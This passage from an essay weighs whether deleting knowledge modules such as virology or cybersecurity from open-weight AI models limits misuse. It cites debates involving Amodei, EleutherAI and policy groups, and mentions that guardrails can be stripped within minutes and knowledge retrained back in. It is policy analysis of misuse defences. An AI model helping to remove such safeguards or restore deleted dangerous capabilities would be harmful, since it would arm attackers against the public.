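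Deleting modules addresses only part of this. Researchers can still inspect and adapt the core, and companies can run it on their own machines. But if the developer deletes the cybersecurity module, criminals lose it and so does a hospital's security team. The developer could offer the team a hosted version with the module on, but then the hospital would depend on a single provider, which the letter warns against. *The 'dangerous' AI models are the ones saving us*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, goes further, claiming that programmers defending against cyberattacks increasingly prefer open models without guardrails.

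Amodei doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He worries that in biology an attacker with a capable model could act quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. If he is right, a developer could use modules to delete virology and leave cybersecurity in. EleutherAI, which led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, signed the letter too, so an organisation can support open weights and still want to keep some knowledge out of them.

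Other critics question whether safety measures for open models are worthwhile at all. According to a Tech Policy Press article that disputes this view, they argue that people can remove guardrails, sometimes within minutes, so testing the original model reveals little about the version criminals use. Deleting knowledge from a model avoids part of this problem because there is no guardrail to remove. Testing the released model then better shows what attackers start with, though they can still add knowledge.

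Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* criticizes Amodei's wording as ambiguous. He supports models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, his support would exclude the best open models unless developers could remove those abilities. Hacking abilities are among the least likely to be removed cleanly.

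The sceptics' best argument is that if one developer deletes its model's cybersecurity module, attackers can use another developer's model instead. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) describes one such model, Kimi K3, as having sophisticated coding abilities, low costs and a lack of guardrails. Elly Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that neither the United States nor China can responsibly deal with catastrophic risks alone, and opposes restricting only American developers. Amodei agrees that testing would have to be global and include China, and thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible. Without cooperation, deletion by American developers protects only until an open model from elsewhere catches up.

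Mistakes are also more serious in an open release. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, a model that passes a badly designed test can spread worldwide and be adapted for harm. Similarly, if a module's boundaries are badly chosen and important virology remains in the core, the developer can't remove it from downloaded copies.

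### When the missing material is easy or hard to find

If the material is easy to find, deletion gives little protection against anyone determined. Lisp manuals and plenty of Lisp code are online, so a user can paste in what a task requires, and someone with modest skills can retrain the model and share it. Deletion still stops casual users who would ask a question but wouldn't look for documents. It may also leave the model worse at the subject even after a lot of retraining, as filtering did in *Deep Ignorance*. Neither effect would help much if one successful misuse could cause a catastrophe.

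Deleting a module can protect private material very well. Suppose a company trains a model partly on its internal Lisp library and publishes the model without the module trained on that library. Outsiders can't paste in the library or train on it unless they steal it, though some of its contents may have leaked into the general weights. Knowledge that nobody has written down is also hard to find, but the model probably never learned it, so deleting a module removes little.

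For dangerous subjects, the most important case is knowledge that is public but scattered across thousands of documents. A model trained on the whole collection can learn it without anybody having picked out the important parts. A person who starts from a model without the module has to find those parts, and may need experts to help. Deleting the module withholds the most in this case, because collecting the data is a bigger obstacle than training on it. But the protection weakens as search tools improve, and it largely disappears if someone publishes a good collection or a model trained on one.
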